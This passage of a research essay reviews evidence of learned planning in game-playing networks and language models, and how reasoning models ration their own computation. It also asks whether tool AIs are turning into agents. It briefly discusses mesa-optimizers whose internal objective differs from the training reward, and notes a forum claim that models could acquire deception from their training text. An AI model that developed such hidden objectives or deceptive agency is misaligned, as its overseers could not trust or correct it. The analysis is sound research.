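It was less clear whether the network *searched*, in the sense of comparing several plans and taking the best. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a value attached to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it did not. A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains more of the mechanism:

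1. The network marks possible first steps next to the boxes, and possible last steps next to the targets.
2. Learned weights extend each route one square at a time, in both directions.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative signals, which travel back along a route and erase the part that doesn't work.
4. If two routes would send the same box in different directions, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker one.

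This is learned search in a fairly ordinary sense, though it compares pieces of routes rather than scoring each complete plan. When the researchers erased the contents of the 59 channels that hold the routes, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the contents of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela's network is much larger than the Sokoban network, and its developers built it to win games, not to study planning. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela's policy network without the tree search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They collected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version didn't, so that simple rules of thumb were less likely to be enough to solve them.

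The network stores information separately for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the information on one square at a time with what the network had computed for a slightly different position. The square where the player's move after the current one would land was unusually important. Replacing the information there typically reduced the probability of the right current move by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. A probe also identified that future move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

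Jenner and colleagues looked only at the best line of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined positions with two roughly equal options. Disrupting the squares involved in one line made the network favor the other, often even when those squares mattered only later in the line. Cruz also found weaker signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, but could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

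The network sometimes finds a winning line but doesn't play it. Sandmann and colleagues read out the move the network favored after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final layer didn't. The look-ahead mechanism was working as usual, but later layers had switched to a safer-looking move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. When the researchers weakened the preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of them.

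Leela's look-ahead is therefore only one of several influences on its choice of move. Finding a search inside a network doesn't show that the search determines what the network does.

### Planning inside language models

A language model can write out a plan, but it may also plan within its layers before it writes anything. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning this way only if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it.

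In one test, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the smallest always wrote "a", while the largest got "an" right more than 80% of the time. Switching off internal features linked to "accountant" made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening those features helped models that had failed.

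This is planning one word ahead. Rhyming couplets require more planning, since the whole second line has to lead to its rhyme. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model chose the word "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line to fit it. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom used it to shape the rest of the line.

Probes can read the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the end of a poem's first line. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models use this information by replacing the state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B then used the other poem's rhyme in the second line up to 63% of the time. The replacement had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although probes could read the rhyme there too. Those models looked back at the last word of the first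 line when they needed the rhyme.

So the evidence for planning is much weaker in language models than in networks that play Sokoban. But Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models, so tests on models of this size may understate how much the largest ones plan. Developers can also deliberately train models to look ahead. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a model that runs its internal state several steps ahead before it outputs the next token, which improved its performance on Sudoku.

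### Models that divide up their own work

Some current systems give a language model much more open-ended control. When a user asks a question about a collection of documents a million tokens long, an ordinary model reads everything at once, and its accuracy tends to fall as the input grows. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) introduced a system that instead places the input in a programming session, where the model writes code to look through it. The model can split the input in any way, send pieces to other language models with questions about them, and combine the answers. If a piece is difficult enough, the model can start another full session to process it in the same way.

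*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the process as a stack. Each call puts a new context on top, and the running model reads only that context and returns only its answer to the level below. The model therefore chooses both the subproblems and the order in which to solve them.

The recursive approach seems to work well. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a recursive version of GPT-5-mini did better than ordinary GPT-5 on difficult tests with long inputs, and each query was cheaper. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) reports that the approach still performed strongly on the OOLONG test with a million tokens, where models that read everything at once did much worse. These comparisons are weaker evidence for premise 2 than they may appear, because some of the benefit may not depend on letting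 the model choose. A program that always cut the input into equal pieces would also keep the model from having to read everything at once.

Engineers also advise the model on how to choose. The instructions in *Recursive Language Models* state that each submodel can read around 500,000 characters, suggest sending ten documents at a time, and recommend grouping small pieces to reduce the number of calls. This advice has much the same purpose as Graves's penalty on computation, but an engineer can change the advice by editing a sentence, whereas Graves had to train a new network to change the penalty.

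Some systems extend this kind of control to the model's own context, letting it delete or summarize parts as it works. This is control in Demski's sense, because the model may be unable to recover a discarded detail that turns out to matter. In other systems, the model learns in training to divide a task among copies of itself that work in parallel. When it chooses how finely to divide the task, it also decides how much hardware to use at once.

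Unlike Bao, which picks from settings that engineers approved, a recursive model can run any program it can write. The session's permissions determine whether such a program can affect anything outside the session.

### Does training favor inner search?

These examples leave open whether learned search is rare or an expected result of training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), the paper that prompted Demski's distinction between selection and control, gives reasons to expect it. Training is itself an optimizer, since it searches for parameters that lead to good performance. Hubinger and colleagues call the resulting network a *mesa-optimizer* if it also runs an optimization.

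One reason a network might learn to search is generalization. Stored responses work for situations like those in training, but a network that searches can work out what to do in a new one. Another reason is compression, since a short search procedure can replace a long list of responses and training tends to favor simpler solutions.

Hubinger and colleagues put the first reason into a simple model. Suppose a network faces *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response. Training can apply a total amount of optimization *P*. It uses *x* of this to build a general search procedure and the rest to tune separate responses. If the procedure then contributes *f*(*x*) in every situation, the average optimization per situation is:

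(*P* − *x*) / *N* + *f*(*x*)

Training should put more effort into the search procedure as long as one more unit of effort adds at least 1/*N* to *f*, where *N* is the number of kinds of situation. With ten kinds, that unit has to add a tenth of a unit to each, but with a million it has to add only a millionth. The share of training effort that should go into search therefore grows with the variety of the task.

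The Sokoban network fits this argument well. It had about 1.3 million parameters and trained on 900,000 levels, which left little room to store a solution for each. The network of Guez and colleagues was trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. The reported fall for I2A in the same test was 34%.

One objection is that real situations have a lot in common, contrary to the model's assumption. A rule of thumb such as "don't push a box into a corner" is short and works on nearly every level. Such rules are also quick to apply, whereas a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of search before it produces an answer. A mixture of rules and search therefore seems more likely than pure search, and that is roughly what Sandmann and colleagues found in Leela.

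It is also unclear how easily training can find a search procedure. Training improves a network by small adjustments, but half of a search procedure might be useless. This was probably less of a problem in Sokoban, where extending a route by one square is likely to help even before the network can discard bad routes. The network's design also helped, because its internal state has a place for each square of the board. A similar network without that layout solved only 74% of levels. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

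Hubinger and colleagues suggested that building explicit search into a system might make its network less likely to learn a search of its own. Leela fits this suggestion poorly. It already has a powerful tree search, but its policy network learned to look ahead anyway, probably because training rewarded the network for predicting what the tree search would find.

The most important reply in defense of tool AI is that a learned search can be limited to the subject of its task. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues argue that their Sokoban network is a real mesa-optimizer, and that its internal standard differs slightly from its training reward. The reward penalized every step, but the signals that represent routes don't record their length. The network usually picks the shorter route only because that route connects first, and the researchers were able to make it take a longer one. Even so, every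 option in its search is a way of moving around a grid. Similarly, a system that searches for mathematical proofs could become far better at it than any human without its search ever including what a proof's reader might do.

The evidence for premise 3 is therefore stronger than it was for databases. But developers trained AlphaZero, Leela and the Sokoban network to choose moves, so it isn't surprising that what these systems learned could also help control computation.

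Recursive language models are a better test because their only task is to answer a question. To divide the question well, a model has to invent subproblems, predict which answers will be useful, and revise its approach as those answers come in. Nobody has found a simple formula that does this for arbitrary questions, so developers use a general-purpose language model. Unlike the Sokoban network, that model has learned about much more than its task, including computers, companies and the people who use its answers.

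## How well reasoning models manage their own thinking

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. The user gets an answer, as with any tool, but the model chooses what to work on along the way and when to stop. Reasoning models are a good test of premise 2 because researchers can compare these choices with a fixed allowance of tokens or with an outside controller's choices.

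### A reward for results alone

A reasoning model controls its computation through the text it writes, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. If it writes "wait" and goes back over an earlier line, it has in effect chosen what to compute next, and it stops reasoning by writing a closing marker. The same network therefore works on the problem (the object level) and manages that work (the metalevel), and it does both by writing tokens.

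*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how training shapes these choices. DeepSeek started with a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. The model, called R1-Zero, wrote 16 responses to each problem. A response earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. The rewards didn't depend on how the model reasoned or for how long. The only limit was 32,768 tokens per response, which DeepSeek later doubled.

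During training, the model's responses grew steadily longer. It checked its work more often, went back to earlier steps, and tried other approaches. It suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Response length and accuracy both jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit on length, so the old limit had probably been cutting off some useful reasoning.

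It is tempting to conclude that the model learned to think longer because thinking longer works. But some of the lengthening may come from the training formula. R1-Zero's training method, GRPO, compares each response with the others to the same problem:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r* is the response's reward, and training makes a response more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, and correct responses earn 1 and incorrect ones 0, then *A* is 1.73 for a correct response and −0.58 for an incorrect one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that GRPO then divides each response's contribution by its length. An incorrect response of 1,000 tokens gets a penalty of 0.00058 per token, while one of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of that. Training therefore discourages long incorrect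 responses less than short ones, so incorrect responses tend to get longer. Among correct responses, the bias favors short ones.

Other experiments fit this account. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that GRPO favors shorter responses when it trains only on correct ones and longer responses when it trains only on incorrect ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds that a simpler training method also produces longer responses when it includes incorrect examples. When Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, incorrect responses stopped getting longer, and the model reasoned about as well as before.

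Nobody has measured how much of R1-Zero's growth in response length came from this bias. The main formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't show the division by length, although that division is part of the same method. The bias also can't explain the rise in accuracy. However, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's starting model already wrote things like "wait" and "let's check" before any reinforcement learning, and that R1-Zero's responses with such passages were not necessarily more accurate. Long responses full of self-correction are therefore weak evidence that a model is managing its computation well.

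### Rewarding the value of a computation

Researchers say a model is *overthinking* when it keeps reasoning after this has stopped helping, and *underthinking* when it gives up too early. Rewarding a model only for correct answers does little to prevent overthinking. The remedy is to penalize each computation, as in the metalevel decision problem.

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built a reward of this kind. Let *x* be the question, *y* the correct answer and *z* the model's written reasoning, with a length of *l* tokens. The reward is:

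log P(*y* | *x*, *z*) − log P(*y* | *x*) − *γ* log *l*

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raised the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The third is a penalty for length, with *γ* set to 0.1. Suppose the probability is 0.2 if the model answers immediately and 0.8 after 100 tokens of reasoning. The gain is 1.39 and the penalty is 0.46, so the reward is 0.93. If the same 100 tokens raise the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, the gain is only 0.05 and the reward is −0.41.

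This measure differs from the value of computation in two ways. It scores a whole piece of reasoning afterward, when the correct answer is known, whereas the model has to decide in advance whether more reasoning is worthwhile. Its length penalty is also logarithmic, so doubling the length always adds 0.07, whether from 50 tokens to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000. The penalty per extra token is therefore smaller for long responses, where overthinking uses the most computing.

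In training, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question and learned to imitate the one with the highest reward among those that led to the correct answer. De Sabbata and colleagues compared this method with STaR, a similar one that selects reasoning only for correctness. On questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic, three models with up to 8 billion parameters wrote 20% to 27% fewer tokens than they did when trained with STaR, and were about as accurate.

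A model could achieve that by writing less every time. De Sabbata and colleagues therefore separated the questions that a small model could answer without reasoning from those it couldn't. The new reward cut Mistral's average length from 98 tokens to 32 on the easy questions, but only from 149 to 125 on the hard ones, so the model learned to adjust its reasoning to the question. However, these were ordinary language models that wrote around a hundred tokens, and a reasoning model may write a hundred times as many.

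### Choosing how long to reason

More recent methods work with small reasoning models. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had made by teaching a smaller network to imitate R1. The model begins each response with one of three words, which commit it to almost no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. A correct answer earns the following, where *L* is the number of tokens after that word and both values of *γ* are slightly below 1:

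| Mode | Reward if correct | Pays best at | Limit in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 1.3 × *γ*₁^*L* | Up to about 800 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Short | 1.2 × *γ*₂^*L* | About 800 to 3,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
| Long | 1 | Above 3,000 tokens | No separate limit |

An answer that exceeds its mode's length limit counts as wrong. An earlier version of the model, trained without such limits, learned to write "short" and then reason at any length.

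On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the adaptive model got 78.2% right with an average of 2,811 tokens, while the original model got 79.6% right with 4,796. A fairer test of premise 2 compares the adaptive model with copies that had the same training but always used one mode. Fixed modes would have needed 27% more tokens to match the adaptive model's accuracy. On easier school problems, the adaptive model used 44% fewer tokens than fixed modes would have needed. On AIME problems, nearly all of which require long reasoning, it had no advantage over them.

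Kassenaar and colleagues also describe a failure in their earlier version, which had only two modes. They trained it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and within 50 training steps it was using the same mode for every problem. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both of the puzzle's difficulty levels, and using more tokens didn't make failed attempts succeed. Premise 1 was false for this puzzle, so choosing between modes had no benefit.

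*When2Think* gives the model finer control. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, started with the same small model, which can either answer directly or reason for as long as it chooses. Before training, they measured how often a reference model solved each problem and how many tokens it used. A correct answer that involves reasoning then earns a bonus proportional to:

e^(−*αT*/*τ*)

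*T* is the number of tokens, *τ* is the reference model's average, and *α* is 0.9 times its success rate. If the reference model always solves a problem, a response of average length earns 41% of the full bonus and one of half that length earns 64%. If it succeeds one time in ten, these figures are 91% and 96%. The bonus therefore strongly rewards brevity on easy problems and hardly rewards it on difficult ones.

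The trained model solved 56% of AIME 2024 problems when given three attempts at each, compared with 46% before training, and used 28% fewer tokens. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school problems, its success rate rose from 79.4% to 85.7%, but its average token use also rose, from 590 to 1,052.

These gains are less impressive when compared with DeepScaleR-Preview, a standard reasoning model trained on the same problems. It solved 58% on AIME 2024 with 8,473 tokens, while the When2Think model needed 10,236. Much of the improvement on hard problems therefore seems to come from further training on mathematics rather than better control of length. The special reward helped more on GSM-Plus, where DeepScaleR-Preview was about as accurate but used more tokens (1,358).

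### Many questions and one budget

All of these tests give each question its own budget, so a model that reasons too long on one question wastes tokens but doesn't reduce the budget for the others. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with one token budget for the whole exam. The models could see every question and its point value from the start, and could work in any order, skip questions, and return to them. After the reasoning ended, the researchers asked for the answers separately, so that writing them down didn't use up the budget.

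A good strategy is to rank the questions by points per token. A 10-point question that takes 2,000 tokens yields 5 points per thousand tokens, while a 12-point question that takes 8,000 yields only 1.5. The model doesn't know these token counts beforehand, so it has to estimate them and abandon a question that turns out to need too many tokens.

Fan and colleagues built 50 exams of each length and reused them with different orders and point values. They tested seven models: two that DeepSeek made by training smaller networks to imitate R1, three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the Flash and Pro versions of DeepSeek-V4. They counted how many tokens each question received and correlated this with its position, its difficulty and its point value. They also compared the scores with those from an equal split, in which the model answered each question separately with the same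 share of the budget. The averages over the seven models were:

| Questions | Effort and position | Effort and difficulty | Effort and point value | Score relative to equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.00 | +2.6 points |
| 10 | −0.38 | 0.26 | 0.04 | −0.4 points |
| 20 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −5.0 points |

The models put less effort into questions near the end, and this pattern was stronger in longer exams. Point values made almost no difference. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared (correlation 0.68). Harder questions got more tokens, but this effect weakened when the budget was tight. Fan and colleagues infer that the models give hard questions more effort because they keep going once they are in the middle of one, not because they plan to.

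On the longest exams, the five smaller models made a real attempt at only 40% of the questions on average. DeepSeek-V4 Flash attempted about as many questions in exams of twenty (4.7) as in exams of ten (4.5).

The few questions that the models reached were often not the best ones to work on. The researchers had each model answer every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, to estimate its points per token. In one set of ten-question exams, the questions that the models worked on overlapped with the best choices by 59%, the same as random selection would give. They overlapped with the earliest questions by 76%. The models also used about a third of their tokens on questions that they had failed even with the higher limit in the separate test.

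The order of the questions could also lower the score directly. In one version, easy questions were worth the most points. When these came first, working through the exam in order was nearly ideal. When the hard, low-value questions came first, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower on average, although the questions and their point values were the same. Most of the other models did about as well in either order. Qwen3-32B tended to begin with later questions when the hard ones came first, so not every model works through the exam in order.

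The prompt may have encouraged the models to take the questions in turn, because it ended by telling them to think through each one carefully. Fan and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to plan the budget wisely. With this instruction, the five smaller models attempted 54% of the questions in twenty-question exams, up from 40%, but their effort followed point values even less than before. A smaller experiment on predicting the output of computer programs gave similar results, and the models followed the printed order almost perfectly.

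The comparison with an equal split is the most direct test of premise 2. With five questions, four of the seven models did better when they managed the budget themselves. On the longest exams, which had twenty questions, all seven did worse than if an engineer had simply divided the budget equally. Poor allocation doesn't explain the whole difference, because under the equal split a model sees one question at a time and can't confuse it with others.

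These results also complicate premise 3. The exams show that a reasoning model can be good at mathematics but bad at deciding which mathematics to do, even though the same network solves the problems and controls the effort.

### Training a model to ration its effort

The models in the exam study may simply have had little practice with shared budgets. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on exams of three mathematics problems with a shared budget of 1,024 tokens. The model sees all three problems but has to answer them in order, without going back. Before each one, it either predicts whether the solution will take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or skips the problem. It learned to do this first from examples and then by reinforcement learning, with one point for each correct answer whose length it had also predicted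 correctly.

On test papers that put harder problems first, with the budget cut to 512 tokens, the training raised the average score from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, scored 0.49. The trained model also did better than its original version on papers of four and five problems, lengths that were not in its training.

Part of this gain must have come from better answers, not just better division of the budget. Even with a loose budget of 4,096 tokens, the trained model scored 1.13 on such papers, while the original scored 0.64. Every problem in the main test was worth the same number of points, so the test doesn't show whether training would fix the indifference to point values that Fan and colleagues found.

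Zhao and colleagues also trained a version without length predictions, which earned points only for correct answers. At the budget used in training, it scored slightly higher than the full method (1.19 against 1.12). At half that budget, it scored 0.68, well below the full method's 0.93. Rewarding only correct answers can apparently teach a model to ration its effort if the budget applies during training, but explicit predictions help it adjust when the budget changes.

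### Control from outside the model

An outside controller doesn't have to solve the problem, so developers can train it for control alone. *Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026) adds a small forecaster to an otherwise unchanged reasoning model. The forecaster uses the question and the reasoning so far to predict the probability of a correct answer after any number of further tokens. The system continues only if the expected increase in that probability exceeds the number of further tokens times *λ*, a value the user can change for each request. For example, if 2,000 more tokens would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.7, the system continues if *λ* is below 0.0001. On mathematics problems, the method used up to 26% less computation than cutting off the reasoning at a fixed length, with the same accuracy.

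*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model, with 4 billion parameters, as the controller. At the end of a paragraph, the controller reads the reasoning and chooses one of four actions: let the reasoner continue, ask it to be brief, tell it to skip unnecessary steps, or tell it to finish. The controller learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and a bonus for the shorter correct ones. The reward doesn't account for the controller's own computing, but Wen and colleagues found that total running time still fell substantially.

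The controller raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoner's average accuracy on four math and science tests from 53.3% to 59.0%, while reducing the number of tokens it wrote by 47%. TH2T, which trains the reasoner to judge difficulty itself, reached 54.5% with 33% fewer tokens. The controller also worked with reasoners it had not been trained with. It raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy from 71.0% to 74.1%. A larger model trained to imitate R1 stayed at about the same accuracy but used 46% fewer tokens.

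Wen and colleagues then used much larger general-purpose models as the controller. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter reasoner scored 50% alone and 56.7% with the trained controller, a difference of only two problems out of 30. With GPT-5.6-Luna or any of three other large models as the controller, it scored between 30% and 37%. These models tended to cut the reasoning short on hard problems. Before training, the small controller had made a similar mistake, and prompted the reasoner to be brief in 87% of its decisions on the hardest MATH-500 problems. After training, it let the reasoner continue 77% of the time.

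Self-management therefore has a modest advantage over a fixed budget, saving tokens when a model has had suitable training and the problems vary in difficulty. Without such training, it can do worse than splitting the budget equally. There is less evidence that it beats a good outside controller. Zhao and colleagues' model scored 0.93 on the hardest papers, against 0.83 for a simple program that divided up the budget. But the model's extra reinforcement learning may also have improved its mathematics, and the program was much cruder than MetaCtrl.

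Whether the controller is inside the reasoner matters little for premise 2, because the product as a whole chooses its own computation either way. It could matter considerably for safety, however. MetaCtrl's controller has only four possible actions and never suggests an answer, so engineers can inspect its decisions much more easily than those a reasoning model makes with every token.

This evidence comes from a limited range of models. Most of the trained methods used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The exam study included two much more capable models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Wen and colleagues did test GPT-5.6-Luna, but only as a controller for a much weaker model. A controller's decisions depend on how accurately it estimates the weaker model's abilities, so GPT-5.6-Luna's poor result doesn't show how well it manages its own reasoning.

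## Whether reasoning models show tools becoming agents

Premise 4 is that competition selects systems that perform better, so systems built as tools acquire the machinery of agents. Reasoning models are a natural test case because several companies compete to sell them and they succeeded chatbots that only answered questions.

The test involves three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that control over computation has spread, so that models now decide how much to compute where a person used to. The second is that agents have spread, so that models now carry out tasks where they used to give advice. The third is that the spread of control led to the spread of agents. Premise 4 strictly requires only the first claim, along with evidence that companies gave models this control because performance improved. But anyone who thinks tools are *turning into* agents also relies on the third.

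Premise 4 would look wrong if companies still set the amount of computation themselves because models were no better at setting it. The causal claim would look doubtful if models became excellent at managing long computations but still only answered questions, or if agents appeared only where companies had deliberately trained models to act.

### How the predictions have fared

In 2012, Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Gwern later predicted that tools would be "less intelligent, efficient, and economically valuable" than agents. In 2023, when ChatGPT was still new, a user of the forum LessWrong asked how the two predictions had held up in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*

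One commenter credited Karnofsky with anticipating generative AI so early, but thought Gwern was winning because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could for the economic value. Elsewhere that year, another person judged both predictions fairly wrong, because a single system had turned out to be useful for far more things than supporters of tool AI expected, yet had hardly any of the agency that their critics thought such generality would require. A third person said they would admit to having been very wrong if, in five years, the most general systems were still little more than autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people, and nobody had coordinated to hold agents back.

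Much of the LessWrong thread was about whether agents would be dangerous, but one commenter pointed out that a model like ChatGPT could pick up agency and deception without being instructed to, because its training text is full of people pursuing goals. If so, a model with no control over its computation could still behave like an agent.

The five years are not up, but agents are clearly already in use. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for programmers building on its Claude models, recommends a setting for coding tasks that run for over half an hour and use millions of tokens. Tools are still in use too. The same guide recommends a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, for jobs such as classifying text and extracting facts from it. Karnofsky was right that tools were possible and useful, and Gwern that agents would have great economic value.

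This doesn't settle premise 4. Agents could have spread just because they don't wait for a person to approve each step, even if every model had used a fixed amount of computation.

### From thinking budgets to effort levels

The products are better evidence about control over computation. Until recently, customers building software on Anthropic's Claude Opus models had to set a fixed token budget if they wanted a model to reason at length before answering. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, Opus 4.6 removed this requirement.

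Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the older arrangement, in which the customer sets a reasoning budget of at least 1,024 tokens with each request. Anthropic suggests starting near that minimum for simple tasks and at 16,000 or more for complex ones. The budget is a target rather than a strict limit, and the model may stop well short of it. So the model already had some control over when to stop reasoning, but with a fixed budget it had to reason on every request.

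Under the newer arrangement, *adaptive thinking*, the model decides on each request whether to reason and for how long. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes how customers can still influence this, mainly by setting an effort level, which Anthropic calls "soft guidance". At the low level, the model skips reasoning on simple tasks. At the high level it almost always reasons, and at the maximum it always does, with no constraint on depth. Customers can also ask in ordinary words for more or less reasoning, although Anthropic warns that the exact phrasing can affect the result.

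Anthropic has deprecated the token budget on the 4.6 models, and from Claude 4.7 onward, a request that includes one returns an error. Customers also can't turn off adaptive thinking on Claude Opus 5.5.

A hard limit still applies to the model's total output, including both reasoning and answer, but it covers only one request at a time. A model that uses tools may need many requests to finish a task. If a customer sets the limit at 16,000 tokens and the task takes 20 requests, the model can write up to 320,000 tokens. The old budget could cover all the reasoning between one user message and the next, though it was only a target.

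Anthropic trains one model to behave differently at each effort level, so the customer, unlike Graves, can change the trade-off between quality and computing without retraining anything. The model then makes the individual decisions. This division is sensible because the customer knows how much a better answer is worth, while the model has more information about how hard the question is. Anthropic advises customers to try several levels on their own tasks, since the gains above the "high" level are uneven.

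### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models describes much the same arrangement. Customers choose an effort level, and at every level the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. A separate limit covers all output, including reasoning the customer never sees. If the model reaches this limit while still reasoning, the customer pays for the tokens and gets no answer. OpenAI suggests allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first.

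Google's change was less abrupt. Its Gemini 2.5 models accept a thinking budget, but most of them adjust their own reasoning unless the customer sets one. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced levels instead, to control the maximum depth of reasoning. According to Google's guide, which covers models up to Gemini 3.8, Gemini 3 models still accept the old budgets, but using one with Gemini 3 Pro may give unexpected results. Even the older models could exceed their budgets, which were approximate.

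| Company | Main control over reasoning | Token budget for reasoning | Can customers switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Five effort levels | Returns an error from Claude 4.7 onward | Not on Opus 5.5; on Haiku 5.5, yes, except at the top two levels |
| OpenAI | Up to seven effort levels, depending on the model | Not among the controls in the guide | Not on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol |
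| Google | Up to four thinking levels | Accepted on Gemini 3 but not recommended | Not on Gemini 3.1 Pro; on 2.5 Flash, yes |

Some newer models also lack the lowest reasoning settings. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could run with no reasoning, but GPT-6.2 Astra rejects that setting. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts the "minimal" level, while Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash return an error.

So control over computation has spread at all three companies, but the reason is less certain. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide from the Amazon business that resells access to Claude, states that the new method "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget. If true, this is what premise 4 predicts, but the claim comes from a company selling the product. Letting the model decide also saves customers from having to choose a budget for every kind of request, which would be a good commercial reason for the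 change even if answers were no better.

Competition has also pushed toward user control. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Fortune (2026) linked its effort setting to business customers' complaints about high AI bills, though earlier Claude models already had the setting. Anthropic also concedes that a fixed budget is still useful to customers who need predictable delays or precise control of costs. These customers want to limit how much the model decides for itself, and the effort setting lets them adjust this but doesn't guarantee a limit.

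### When effort includes action

In a product that can act, the effort setting affects what the model does as well as how long it reasons. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes the setting in Anthropic's programming assistant, which can read a customer's files, edit them and run tests. Higher effort makes the model reason for longer, read more files, check more of its work and get further through a task before it consults the user. At lower effort, the model is more likely to ask the user for missing information than to use tokens finding it.

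The same network produces reasoning, requests to use a tool and messages to the user, all as tokens in the same loop. Hallie gives the example of a model that plans to fix a bug by investigating three possible causes. If the first check finds the bug, the model usually drops the other two. It is judging whether another check is worthwhile, and it judges in much the same way whether the check would be a paragraph of reasoning or a test run on the customer's computer.

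This is good evidence for premise 3, and it gives the causal claim a plausible mechanism. A customer who wants a more careful answer raises the effort level and gets a system that does more by itself and consults people less. But Anthropic built this connection on purpose. Hallie explains that the company trained the model how to behave at each level. Anthropic could presumably have trained a model to respond to higher effort by reasoning longer and asking more questions.

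### What reasoning training does by itself

A better test of the causal claim would be whether models trained only to reason become more inclined to act. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, distinguishes training that rewards a model's intermediate reasoning steps from training that rewards its use of tools, search, memory and interaction with an environment. It states that a reasoning model that only writes text is "not yet a full agent", and that one which can run programs, inspect the results and revise its plan has become a sequential decision-maker. But a model reasoning in text already makes a sequence of decisions about what to compute, so the more important difference is what those decisions can affect.

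*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) compares teaching tool use to an ordinary instruction-following model and to a model that has already learned to reason at length. On problems that need a lot of reasoning, the reasoning models often avoided the tools. Training them first to imitate examples of tool use got them to use tools and made further training work significantly better. The ordinary models, which learned reasoning and tool use together, still ended up ahead. The paper's explanation is that established habits of internal reasoning conflict with tool use, so part of the training goes into suppressing overthinking.

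This is evidence against the idea that learning to reason also makes a model more of an agent. If learning to manage a long computation made a model generally more inclined to act, the reasoning models should have taken up tools more readily than ordinary ones. Instead they had learned to do the work within their own reasoning. However, they may have avoided tools only because their earlier training included none. Willingness to use tools is also a narrow measure of agency, since a model that rarely uses them could still be persistent or pursue goals that nobody gave it.

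The models in Fan and colleagues' exams persisted with hard questions, but an agent trying to maximize its score would have given more attention to the point values.

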